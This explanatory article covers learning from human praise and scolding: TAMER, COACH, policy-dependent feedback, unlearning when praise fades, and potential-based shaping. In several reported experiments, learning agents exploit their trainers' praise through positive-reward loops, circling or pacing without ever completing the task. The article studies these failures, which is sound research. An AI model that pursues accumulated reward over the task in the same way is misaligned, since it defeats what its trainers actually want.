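# What goes wrong when human feedback that depends on the learner's behaviour is optimized as a fixed reward

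## Learning from praise and scolding: the background

Interactive shaping teaches a computer program or robot a task by approving or disapproving of what it does. A human trainer watches the learner act and presses a button when something goes well or badly, and the learner receives each press as a number. In the thesis *Learning from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox (2012) argued that the method is useful because most people who will use robots cannot program them and may not know in detail how to do the task, but can teach by judging what they see.

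The method works fairly well. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave nine people two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval, and had them train programs to play Tetris. After two practice runs, the trainers' programs cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Programs that learned from the game score alone had barely started to improve by then, though some cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

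Other set-ups allow finer judgements. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without crossing green ones. After every step the trainer moved a slider labelled from praise and treats down to scolding and a mild electric shock. The software converted the slider's position to a number between −50 and 50, with "do nothing" at zero. One of the researchers also trained a small wheeled robot with a Nintendo Wii controller, whose buttons sent +1, +4 or −1.

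In each case the learner gets a stream of numbers, and its designer has to decide how to interpret them. The obvious choice is to treat them as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This lets the designer use a lot of existing theory, but it also involves assumptions that human trainers tend to violate.

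### Reward, return and advantage

One small example can explain all the basic terms. A virtual dog stands at a fork, two steps from its goal. Its first step can go onto a path or into a flower bed, and its second step reaches the goal either way. The dog gets a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping into the flower bed.

The dog's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing actions, where π(s,a) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. A poorly trained dog might choose the bed with probability 0.8 and the path with probability 0.2.

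A *reward function*, R(s,a), is a fixed rule that scores each action in each situation. Here R(fork, bed) = −1 and R(fork, path) = 0.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards weighted down by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the path gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the bed gives −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. At γ = 0, only the reward for the immediate step would count, and at γ = 1, the 5 at the goal would count in full however long the dog took to reach it.

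Two *value functions* describe what a learner can expect. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a now and following policy π afterwards. V^π(s) is the expected return from following π straight away, so it is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the learner takes each action:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (expected V^π of the next situation)

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(s,a) Q^π(s,a)

At the fork, Q^π is 4.5 for the path and 3.5 for the bed. The poorly trained dog therefore has V^π = 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.7.

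The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

In their review of the field, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) describe the advantage as whether an action does better or worse than expected. For the poorly trained dog, the path has an advantage of 4.5 − 3.7 = +0.8 and the bed has an advantage of −0.2.

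Now suppose the dog improves and takes the path eight times out of ten. V^π rises to 4.3, and the advantage of the path drops to +0.2 because the path is now compared with better average behaviour. The path is exactly as good as before, and the reward function has not changed.

The *optimal advantage*, A*, removes this dependence by comparing every action with the best possible policy instead of the current one. At the fork, A* is 0 for the path and −1 for the bed, whatever the dog's current policy. An optimal advantage is never positive, since no action can beat the best policy.

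### What a fixed reward assumes

Treating feedback as a reward assumes two things. The first is that feedback depends only on the situation and the action, so we can write it as f(s,a). If the trainer gives +1 for stepping onto the path today, the same step from the same fork gets +1 next week. The second is that the learner should maximize the sum of the feedback. Two presses of +1 then make up for a −2, and a longer stretch of praise is better than a shorter one.

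These assumptions can fail separately. A consistent trainer might give +1 for every correct step and mean only "that was right". Such feedback is fixed, but adding it up would be a mistake, since twenty correct steps are no better than ten if ten are enough to reach the goal.

Feedback can also change with the learner's behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues call this *policy-dependent feedback*. We can write it as f(s,a;π), where the number given for action a in situation s also depends on the learner's policy π. But the trainer never sees π and has to estimate it from the learner's actions.

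Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, had already conjectured that people give feedback of this kind, rewarding improvement rather than absolute quality. They gave the example of school mathematics, where people don't punish a bright ten-year-old for not knowing calculus or keep rewarding a pupil in the last year of high school for long division. They had not tested the idea, but MacGlashan and colleagues later found in an experiment that people praised or scolded the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before.

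Poole and Lee list feedback's dependence on the learner's behaviour among the strengths of human input. A trainer who reacts to what the learner is currently doing can correct bad behaviour as it appears, which a reward function written in advance cannot do.

### Three habits of animal trainers

Professional trainers also give feedback that depends on the learner's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues take three habits of this kind from a standard textbook on behaviour modification.

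Trainers learn to praise a behaviour less as the animal adopts it (the textbook idea is "diminishing returns"). This saves effort and lets training taper off, so it never has to end on a particular day.

They also learn to scale feedback to the size of the change in behaviour. They give a lot of praise for a large improvement and a little for a slight one, and they scale scolding the same way when behaviour gets worse. The learner can infer from these differences which parts of the task matter most.

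The remaining habit is to praise a half-right action while it is still an improvement, and to scold it later, once the learner can do better. Knox and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a dog must learn to jump up and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the trainer rewards the dog for approaching the wall. Once it does so reliably, the trainer gives fewer and weaker rewards for approaching and saves the large ones for touching the wall, and later for touching it higher up. Without these intermediate rewards, the dog might never jump, and the trainer would have nothing to praise.

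Animal trainers call this "shaping", and interactive shaping is named after it. Reinforcement learning researchers often use the same word for a different technique, adding an extra term to a programmed reward.

All three habits follow if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues show this with three actions in a single situation, for a learner that already behaves perfectly everywhere else. Let the actions be worth 0, 1 and 2, in the sense that these are their Q-values. The values stay put, because nothing the learner does in this one situation affects what happens afterwards. Only V^π moves:

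| What the learner currently does | V^π | Advantage of the worst action (worth 0) | Advantage of the middle action (worth 1) | Advantage of the best action (worth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Each action equally often | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always the best action | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action has an advantage of +1 when the learner is doing the worst action and −1 when it is doing the best, so a trainer who follows the table praises the middle action early and scolds it late. Praise for the best action falls from +2 to zero as the learner adopts that action. In the top row, switching to the best action receives twice as much praise as switching to the middle one.

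The actions rank in the same order in every row, with a gap of 1 between neighbours, but the zero point shifts, and so does the sign of the feedback. A learner that compared feedback only within one row would rank the actions correctly. But feedback arrives one action at a time while the policy is changing, so a learner can easily compare feedback from the top row with feedback from the bottom row. An early +1 for the middle action then looks better than a late 0 for the best action.

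The table describes an idealized trainer. People have only a rough idea of the learner's policy, and their feedback may differ in size from the values shown here even where the signs agree. MacGlashan and colleagues still thought the advantage was a good enough model of human feedback to base a learner on, and they called that learner COACH.

### Two learners that take feedback as a target

Older methods aim at the number itself. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from each action. Suppose the learner takes action a in situation s, receives feedback f and arrives in situation s′. It then changes its estimate by

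ΔQ(s,a) = α [f + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves towards its target. The target is the feedback just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the current estimate is 1, the feedback is +1, the best next action has an estimate of 2 and γ = 0.9, then the target is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. With α = 0.5, the estimate rises from 1 to 1.9. Most of the target comes from feedback the learner expects later, which is how future praise makes an action attractive now.

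The theory behind Q-learning assumes a fixed reward in both senses. Several early projects nevertheless used human feedback as the reward in Q-learning or similar algorithms, including one with a virtual cook and one with a software character in an online chat world. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that such projects had mostly set the discount factor γ between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas it is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead counted for about 13% of its full value.

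TAMER takes this to the extreme and does not look ahead at all. The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", and Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced it as a way to turn the whole problem into prediction. The learner keeps a prediction Ĥ(s,a) of the feedback that the trainer will give for each action. When feedback arrives, it corrects the prediction:

ΔĤ(s,a) = α [f − Ĥ(s,a)], if f is not zero

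TAMER then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the prediction starts at 0 and α = 0.5, one press of +1 moves it to 0.5 and a second moves it to 0.75. In the Q-learning example above, TAMER would not have changed its estimate, because the predicted and received feedback were both 1.

This is the simplest form of the rule. The Tetris program stored a weight for each feature of the game and adjusted those weights instead of separate predictions. A feature might describe the shape of the pile, for example. Feedback on one move therefore also changed the predictions for similar moves.

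TAMER's update rule is the Q-learning rule with γ = 0, except that the learner skips the update when feedback is zero. It does this because silence is ambiguous. Knox and Stone point out that the trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because the behaviour is now satisfactory.

The argument for ignoring the future is that the trainer has already taken it into account. Knox and colleagues give the example of a move in checkers that loses no piece now but will lose the game later. A trainer who sees this scolds the move at once, so a learner that also added up the feedback on later moves would be repeating the trainer's work. This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it means TAMER does not need to assume that feedback is meant to be summed.

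TAMER's relation to the other assumption is less clear. Its designers expected the trainer's feedback to be a "moving target" and recommended prediction methods that give more weight to recent feedback, so that predictions could keep up. But these methods track changes in feedback without identifying their cause. When praise for a correct action shrinks, the rule above responds the same way whether the trainer has changed their mind or is satisfied.

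Three failures follow from treating feedback as a target in these ways. The learner can unlearn a behaviour that the trainer still wants, because praise for it has weakened or stopped. It can alternate between good and bad behaviour, as changes in its own policy cause praise for an action to stop and resume. If it adds up its feedback, it can also go round in circles, collecting praise for good steps without ever finishing the task, which Knox named the "positive circuits" problem. Steady praise is enough to cause this circling, even if the trainer's standards never change.

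## How a learned behaviour is lost when praise weakens or stops

A learner can lose a behaviour while its trainer is still praising that behaviour. Suppose a robot can either stay where it is or drive forward, and its trainer wants it to stay. The trainer praised staying generously at first, so the robot predicts feedback of 5 for "stay". It predicts 3 for "go forward" because driving forward was right in another lesson. The robot picks the action with the higher prediction, so it stays.

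The trainer is satisfied and gives a single +1. TAMER's rule moves the prediction part of the way towards the feedback just received. With a step size of 0.6,

new prediction for "stay" = 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6

"Go forward" is still at 3, so the robot drives off.

The same +1 would have raised a prediction of 0 to 0.6. The rule raises a prediction when the praise is above it and lowers it when the praise is below it, even if the praise is positive. Here, any feedback below about 1.7 makes the robot switch, while a +2 would have left "stay" at 3.2. A smaller step size only delays the switch. With a step size of 0.2, repeated presses of +1 lower "stay" to 4.2, 3.56, 3.05 and then 2.64, so the robot leaves after the fourth press.

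The prediction for "go forward" doesn't change during this time, because the robot isn't going forward. The robot therefore compares weak recent praise for staying with strong earlier praise for going forward. If both predictions had shrunk to a fifth, they would be 1 for staying and 0.6 for going forward, and the robot would still stay.

### Silence as a zero

Some learners record silence as feedback of 0, which is worse than any praise. If we ignore future value for now, Q-learning with a step size of 0.2 multiplies the estimate by 0.8 after each silent repetition. Three silent repetitions therefore lower the estimate for "stay" from 5 to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56. The robot now prefers to drive forward, although the trainer has only stayed silent.

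The behaviour is lost more slowly when the learner counts future value. Staying leaves the robot in the same situation, where the best estimate is still 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target after a silent step is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and the estimate only falls to 4.99. It would take 256 silent steps to drop below 3. A press of +1 would raise the estimate, since the target would be 1 + 4.95 = 5.95. Faint praise is therefore less of a problem for a learner that looks ahead in this example, but such a learner also adds up praise, which leads to circling.

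### One lesson overwriting another

Forgetting can also happen when the trainer's standards stay constant and the trainer is never silent. This happens in learners that, like the Tetris program, store weights for features instead of a separate prediction for every situation.

Suppose the prediction of 5 for staying near a ball consists of 3 from a weight for "ball in view" and 2 from a general weight for staying, which applies everywhere. The trainer then scolds the robot with −1 for staying near a cylinder. The robot had predicted 2 there, from the general weight alone, so the error is −3. With a step size of 0.3 on each weight, the general weight drops by 0.9. This lowers the prediction for staying near the ball from 5 to 4.1, though the trainer hasn't changed their mind about the ball.

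Weaker praise, silence recorded as zero, and shared weights can each cause forgetting on their own, and they need different fixes. Ignoring silence doesn't prevent the forgetting caused by weaker praise. Storing every situation separately would stop lessons from overwriting each other, but a single +1 could still lower the value of "stay" from 5 to 2.6.

### The TurtleBot study

MacGlashan and colleagues saw this kind of forgetting on the wheeled robot they trained with a Wii controller. The robot, a TurtleBot with a camera, chose every 33 milliseconds between driving forward, backing up, turning either way and doing nothing. The trainer taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

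- push–pull: approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near;
- hide: back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one;
- ball following: drive to the ball;
- alternate: go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- cylinder navigation: drive to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the first three directly and built the other two out of parts. For "alternate", the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away once it was near, and separately learned the same for the cylinder. With both objects present, it should shuttle between them. For "cylinder navigation", the trainer used a technique from animal training called luring. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally gave a single +4 to reward what it had done on the way.

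COACH learned all five behaviours with the same settings, each in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. TAMER, working from the same image features, learned the three direct behaviours but failed at the two built from parts. It tended to forget in every case, and the trainer had to repeat feedback for old decisions after teaching new ones. In "alternate", training on the cylinder damaged what the robot had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course when it had to go back.

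MacGlashan and colleagues attribute the failure at luring to TAMER's inability to reinforce a long stretch of behaviour, so it is probably unrelated to unlearning. Their TAMER assigned each press to what the robot had done between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. In COACH, a +4 reached back much further, and its effect on past actions halved only about every four minutes.

To isolate the forgetting, they constructed a case in which TAMER "consistently unlearns behavior". The robot was supposed to stay whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and rewarded staying with many rapid presses, which added up to a large signal. Then the trainer showed it the cylinder alone and taught it to drive forward. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

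MacGlashan and colleagues don't report the robot's internal predictions, but the opening example fits what happened. Suppose the ball contributes 5 to the prediction for staying and the cylinder contributes 3 to the prediction for driving forward. With both in view, the robot predicts 5 for staying and receives 1, an error of −4. A step size of 0.3 on each weight lowers the ball's contribution to staying from 5 to 3.8 and the cylinder's from 0 to −1.2. The prediction for staying is now 2.6, below the 3 for driving forward. The weak praise also damages the original lesson, since the prediction for staying with the ball alone is now 3.8. Two of the causes work together here, because shared weights carry both lessons into a situation the robot has never seen, and weak praise then lowers the prediction for staying.

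The forgetting in "alternate" is harder to explain. The image features distinguished the colours of the ball and the cylinder, so training on one object should have had little effect on behaviour toward the other. But each action also had a general preference that applied whatever the camera saw, and either this or the trainer's deliberate tapering of praise could have caused the forgetting.

MacGlashan and colleagues call these results qualitative. They don't report how many runs they did or how much TAMER forgot. The only trainer was a co-author who used diminishing praise on purpose, which favours COACH over TAMER. The study is good evidence that unlearning happens on a real robot where we would expect it from the arithmetic, but it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary trainer would run into it.

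### Which versions of TAMER are exposed

MacGlashan and colleagues explain the ball-and-cylinder case by saying that TAMER does not treat zero reward as special. This seems to conflict with TAMER's rule of skipping the update when feedback is zero. The rule appears in the 2008 paper, where Knox and Stone call an action without feedback an "unlabeled sample", and in both algorithms they published in 2009, one for slow tasks such as Tetris and one for tasks too fast for the trainer to judge single actions. Shah, Halpern and colleagues also reprint the original algorithm, including this rule, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021).

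The two accounts are compatible if "special" has two meanings. In the original TAMER, zero is special as an input because it switches learning off. But it doesn't divide feedback that raises a prediction from feedback that lowers it, since feedback just above zero can also lower a prediction. The ball-and-cylinder case involves a positive reward, so only the second meaning, zero as a dividing line, matters there, and MacGlashan and colleagues are right about that.

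Shah and colleagues note that there are several versions of TAMER, and the versions differ in what they are exposed to. The TurtleBot ran a variant from Knox's thesis, *Learning from Human-Generated Reward*, that spreads feedback over recent actions. MacGlashan and colleagues list its settings but refer readers to earlier work for their meaning, so their study doesn't settle whether silence alone could make that variant forget. For their simulations they used a much simpler rule, which adds the feedback to the estimate and never compares the two:

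ΔĤ(s,a) = αf

Under this rule, with a step size of 0.2, a press of +1 raises the estimate for "stay" from 5 to 5.2. Neither weak praise nor silence can lower an estimate, so if this version does badly in a simulation, the cause must be something else.

| Learner | +1 when the estimate is 5 | Silence | Can one lesson overwrite another through shared weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a separate entry for each action and no future value | Estimate falls | Estimate falls | No |
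| TAMER as published in 2008 and 2009 | Estimate falls | No change | Yes |
| TAMER on the TurtleBot | Estimate falls | Not stated | Yes |
| Simplified TAMER in the simulations | Estimate rises | No change | No |
| COACH on the TurtleBot | Behaviour gets stronger | No change | Yes, in principle |

COACH escapes the first two problems because it never compares feedback with a prediction: positive feedback strengthens an action, and zero leaves it alone.

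As a result, a trainer who stops giving feedback to the original TAMER does no harm, but one who keeps giving faint praise can undo the training. This may be why unlearning didn't show up in the Tetris experiments. Knox and Stone reported that, of the programs they compared that learn to predict a value or a reward, only TAMER clearly did not unlearn. They based this on training by one of the authors, since the other trainers usually stopped once the program was playing well enough. Most had stopped by the end of the fifth game. After that, the programs' behaviour stayed fixed, whereas a program that counted every move without feedback as a zero would have kept changing its predictions.

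### Whether trainers really taper their feedback

All of this matters only if people give less praise as a learner improves. Some of the evidence comes from Cobot, a software character that learned from users of an online chat world. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), co-written by Charles Isbell of the Cobot project, cites that work as evidence that people give more positive than negative reward, and that they stop giving positive reward once the learner seems to have learned the task. In an earlier version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues mention that the Cobot researchers had reported difficulties caused by diminishing feedback.

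The Tetris trainers' total feedback per game also fell sharply after rising until the third game, although the games lasted about as long as before. But these trainers said they stopped because they didn't think they could make the program play any better, and someone can think that without being happy with how it plays.

Trainers may also give less feedback because they get tired, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge. A bored trainer presses fewer buttons whatever the learner does. Counting presses can't separate boredom from satisfaction, because a learner usually improves as its trainer gets tired.

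In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues report two experiments, again with Tetris programs that learned through TAMER. In the first, they told 27 students that the program was learning from them and 30 others that they were only commenting on a recording. They mainly expected that people who knew they were teaching would cut their feedback drastically once the program was doing reasonably well. But the two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs played about equally well.

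In the second experiment, some of the programs switched to moves they rated lower when their trainer's feedback became less frequent. Those trainers gave more feedback overall. This counts against exhaustion as the full explanation for the decline in feedback, since exhausted trainers would not have given more. The result fits the idea that trainers had cut back because nothing needed correcting, but it would also fit boredom if a sudden run of bad moves is more interesting to watch.

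A trainer may praise a behaviour less because they are satisfied or because they are tired. If the praise is equally weak in both cases, the learner's estimate of the behaviour's value falls by the same amount. The reason still matters for what the learner should conclude from silence, which is a sign of approval only if the trainer is satisfied.

### What silence can mean

People giving feedback are often silent, so a designer needs to decide how the learner should interpret silence. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* asked 26 people to judge recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they were silent 30% of the time. The recordings couldn't improve in response to feedback, so people weren't reducing their feedback because the player was learning from it.

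Cederborg and colleagues then told half the group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that silence would mean it could have done better. They fed the judgements to a learning program and measured its average score over 1,000 games on each of two boards. With no instructions about silence, the scores were 462 and 413. When silence meant "no mistake", they fell to 447 and 371. When it meant "could have done better", they were 459 and 410, almost the same as with no instructions. Perhaps people who expected silence to count as approval held back praise that the program could have used. Each half had only 13 people, and the published margins of error probably make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is, because they come from running the program 30 times on each person's data.

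Another approach is to work out what silence means for a particular trainer. *Learning Something from Nothing* treats withholding feedback as a third option for trainers, besides praise and scolding. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a learner called SABL that estimates how often its trainer gives explicit praise and scolding. A trainer might praise half of all correct actions, scold 90% of wrong ones, and otherwise stay silent. Silence would then follow 50% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones. If the learner initially thought an action was equally likely to be right or wrong, one silence should raise its confidence that the action was right to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. If the trainer instead praised nearly every correct action and rarely scolded wrong ones, silence would suggest that the action was wrong.

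These percentages are accurate only while the trainer's habits stay the same. If the trainer praises every correct action at first but hardly any later, a learner that still relies on the early rates will take the later silence as a sign of mistakes.

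## How praise for good steps produces loops that never finish the task

A trainer whose standards never change can still produce a learner that never finishes the task. For example, suppose a dog is in a corridor, three steps from its house. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the house, 0 for every step away and +5 for going in. The lesson ends once the dog is inside.

When the dog is one step from the door, going in earns 5 and nothing after that, because the praise stops. The dog could instead step back for 0, step forward for +1, and go on like this forever. The return from pacing is

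0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

With a discount factor of 0.99, this comes to about 49.7, nearly ten times the return from going in, so a learner that maximizes its return will pace in front of the door. The dog prefers to go in only if its discount factor is below about 0.905, where the two returns are equal.

Praise for good steps can cause the "positive circuits" problem. A positive circuit, or positive-reward loop, is a sequence of actions that returns the learner to where it started with a positive feedback total. It keeps the learner from finishing the task when the learner gives enough weight to future feedback and finishing would end that feedback.

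The trainer could offer more for going in, but with γ = 0.99 the reward would have to exceed 49.7, and with γ = 1 no reward is large enough. Scolding the dog for each backward step works with smaller numbers, but the scolding has to reach about −0.89 before the dog prefers the house. At −0.5, half the strength of the praise, pacing is still worth 24.6. Some trainers might also give the last step the same +1 as the others, since it is just one more correct step. The dog would then pace at any discount factor above about 0.62.

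The feedback in this example doesn't depend on the dog's policy, since a step forward always gets +1. The mistake is to add up the trainer's feedback as if it were reward. TAMER would avoid this because at the door it would only compare predicted feedback of 5 with predicted feedback of 0.

### How much of the feedback is praise

These loops are a practical problem only if people give a lot of praise, and they seem to. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 18 people trained a virtual cook. In the first quarter of training, when the cook generally performed worst, 16 of them gave more positive than negative feedback. Over the whole experiment, about 70% of the feedback was positive.

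Knox and Stone also reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER programs, 27 on Tetris and 19 on a driving task. Of these trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more positive than negative feedback.

### The mountain car and the maze

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone tested what happens when a learner adds up feedback of this kind. The driving task was "mountain car", a standard problem where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. TAMER had already learned to predict each of the 19 trainers' feedback. Knox and Stone froze these predictions and used each set as the reward function for a new learner, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each learner made 4,000 attempts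 of at most 400 steps.

With γ = 1, all 19 reward functions produced a car that used up its 400 steps without reaching the top, the worst possible result. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The cars with γ = 1 often drove well at first and got worse as they learned more. But for each of the 19 trainers, the car collected more predicted feedback per attempt with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars with γ = 1, and each kept going round roughly the same circuit.

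The predictions were frozen, so the feedback could not change with the car's behaviour during the test. This makes the experiment good evidence that adding up feedback is harmful in itself, although predictions fitted to a whole training session can also contain loops that come from mixing feedback from different stages. A bigger weakness is that the trainers had taught a learner that didn't look ahead, and they might have given different feedback to one that did.

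In a second experiment, people therefore trained the far-sighted learners directly. Knox and Stone recruited 50 people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each robot had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and training stopped once it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone excluded faulty records and people who gave hardly any feedback, which left 42 trainers.

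The robot's learning program, which Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER, adds a standard planning method called value iteration to TAMER. Value iteration treats TAMER's predictions as rewards and repeatedly updates the value of each cell from the values of the cells next to it. The program updated every cell in the maze about 40 times for each step the robot took, so the robot nearly always did what was best according to the current predictions. If the robot failed, the cause was probably the objective rather than slow learning.

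The robots did worse as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. With seven to ten trainers at each discount factor, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. At the end of training, the predicted rewards for 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive-reward loop. A robot that maximized those predicted rewards with γ = 1 would never have gone to the water.

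In each group, the robots that never reached the water were exactly those whose ratio of praise to scolding was above a certain cut-off. The cut-off fell as the discount factor rose, so robots that gave more weight to future rewards failed at lower ratios. This would explain why earlier projects had mostly settled on low discount factors.

Every trainer in the γ = 0 group gave more praise than punishment, while most trainers in the γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 groups gave more punishment. At least one trainer had noticed that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But half of the trainers who mostly punished the robot still created a loop somewhere in the maze.

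Giving only scolding would remove every loop. The learner would then try to end the lesson as soon as possible, which is fine if it can end the lesson only by succeeding. Knox and Stone later added a pit that also ended the lesson and was closer to the start than the water was. In that maze, a far-sighted robot that received only scolding would probably jump into the pit again and again.

### Whether people remove the loops they create

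Trainers might fix the problem themselves if they saw a learner exploiting their praise. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) uses a task in which such exploitation is easy to see. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a yard of nine tiles. It should walk up the left side and along the top to its house, which takes four steps, and stay off the other four tiles, which are a garden.

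Ho and colleagues first asked 39 people to judge 24 single moves on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, which the software converted to numbers from −1 to +1. Each move was by a different dog, so the feedback couldn't depend on a dog's earlier moves. They then added up each person's feedback for a six-step loop, in which a dog takes three correct steps along the path, turns into the garden and comes out where it started. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

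Ho, Cushman and colleagues analysed the same data for loops of any kind in a longer report, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They calculated that a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 that maximized each person's feedback would end up in a loop for 38 of the 39 people.

When Ho and colleagues asked, 35 of the 39 trainers said a dog would rather get two scoldings and four lots of praise than nothing at all. So even if the slider numbers don't capture how bad people think a scolding is, most trainers' answers imply that a dog that cared only about its total would accept some scolding to get the praise.

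The trainers mostly followed one of two patterns. Fifteen praised correct moves and scolded wrong ones. Another 16 praised any step onto a path tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house, so a dog could earn praise on every step by pacing along the path. Most of these 16 had understood the task, since only five failed to mention the house when asked beforehand what they would teach.

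It made little difference whether the feedback was physical or verbal. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new people, half of whom could give shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, while the other half could only scold and praise. The feedback contained loops for 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group, so people apparently use biscuits and praise in much the same way.

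Loops were less of a problem when trainers taught one dog over time. In this version, the dog improved according to a script, whatever feedback it got. For 37 trainers, the dog walked the six-step loop after two perfect days. Their feedback for the loop totalled +0.67 on average, and 24 of them gave a positive total. Another 41 trainers saw seven perfect days before the loop, and their average total was +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero.

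Fading praise can therefore make a learner forget a behaviour, but it also reduces the reward for looping. It doesn't solve the looping problem, because people were still praising the steps on the way to the house even after seven perfect days, and a learner that loops early would never have those perfect days.

Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 180 people each, in which people taught programs that really learned from their feedback. Four of the six programs maximized the sum of the feedback, and two treated it as evidence about which actions the trainer considered correct. People taught all six to stay on the path. They could generally also teach the two that treated feedback as evidence to go into the house, but they had much less success with the four that maximized it, which tended to collect praise on the path instead.

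People did not respond by giving less praise for steps along the path. In the first experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. The planners were better at exploiting the praise, and in all three experiments people were less successful at teaching them the whole task. The main result was the same without the dog's random moves, which might have hidden the exploitation, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy walking to the bathroom.

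Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished walking backwards or into the garden. All six programs learned the task from these teachers, so it was not too hard for them. The human trainers could have given similar feedback, but they had only ten short "days" of training. With more time, or an explanation of how the program added up their feedback, they might have changed their approach.

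These results can be consistent with the maze study, where trainers scolded far-sighted robots more. The maze study compared total praise with total scolding, while Ho and colleagues measured praise for particular correct steps. A robot that goes in circles makes many wrong moves, so it can get more scolding in total even if each correct step earns as much praise as before.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

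Programmed rewards can cause the same problem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near its starting point, collecting the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses avoid this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the learner gets a bonus of

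F(s,s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. This is potential-based shaping. With γ = 1, the bonus is just the change in potential, so the learner loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way there. The bonuses around any loop add up to zero.

With γ below 1, we need to discount the later bonuses before adding them:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

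The term γφ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, and so is γ²φ(s₂), and so on, leaving only γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀) after n steps. The first term is zero if the learner reaches a goal with a potential of zero, and it approaches zero if the learner goes on forever. The total is then −φ(s₀), which depends on where the learner starts but not on what it does, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best.

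We can check this in the corridor by setting the potential to minus the number of steps left, which makes it −2 two steps from the house, −1 at the door and 0 inside. With γ = 0.99, stepping back from the door earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98, and stepping forward again earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = +1.01. If the dog paces like this forever, the discounted bonuses add up to exactly 1. Going in also earns a bonus of 0 + 1 = 1. Since the bonuses are equal, the separate +5 for going in makes it better than pacing.

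Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment. Human trainers would therefore have to scold a step back about as strongly as they praise a step forward. The average total of +1.20 in the dog experiment suggests that they don't do this naturally.

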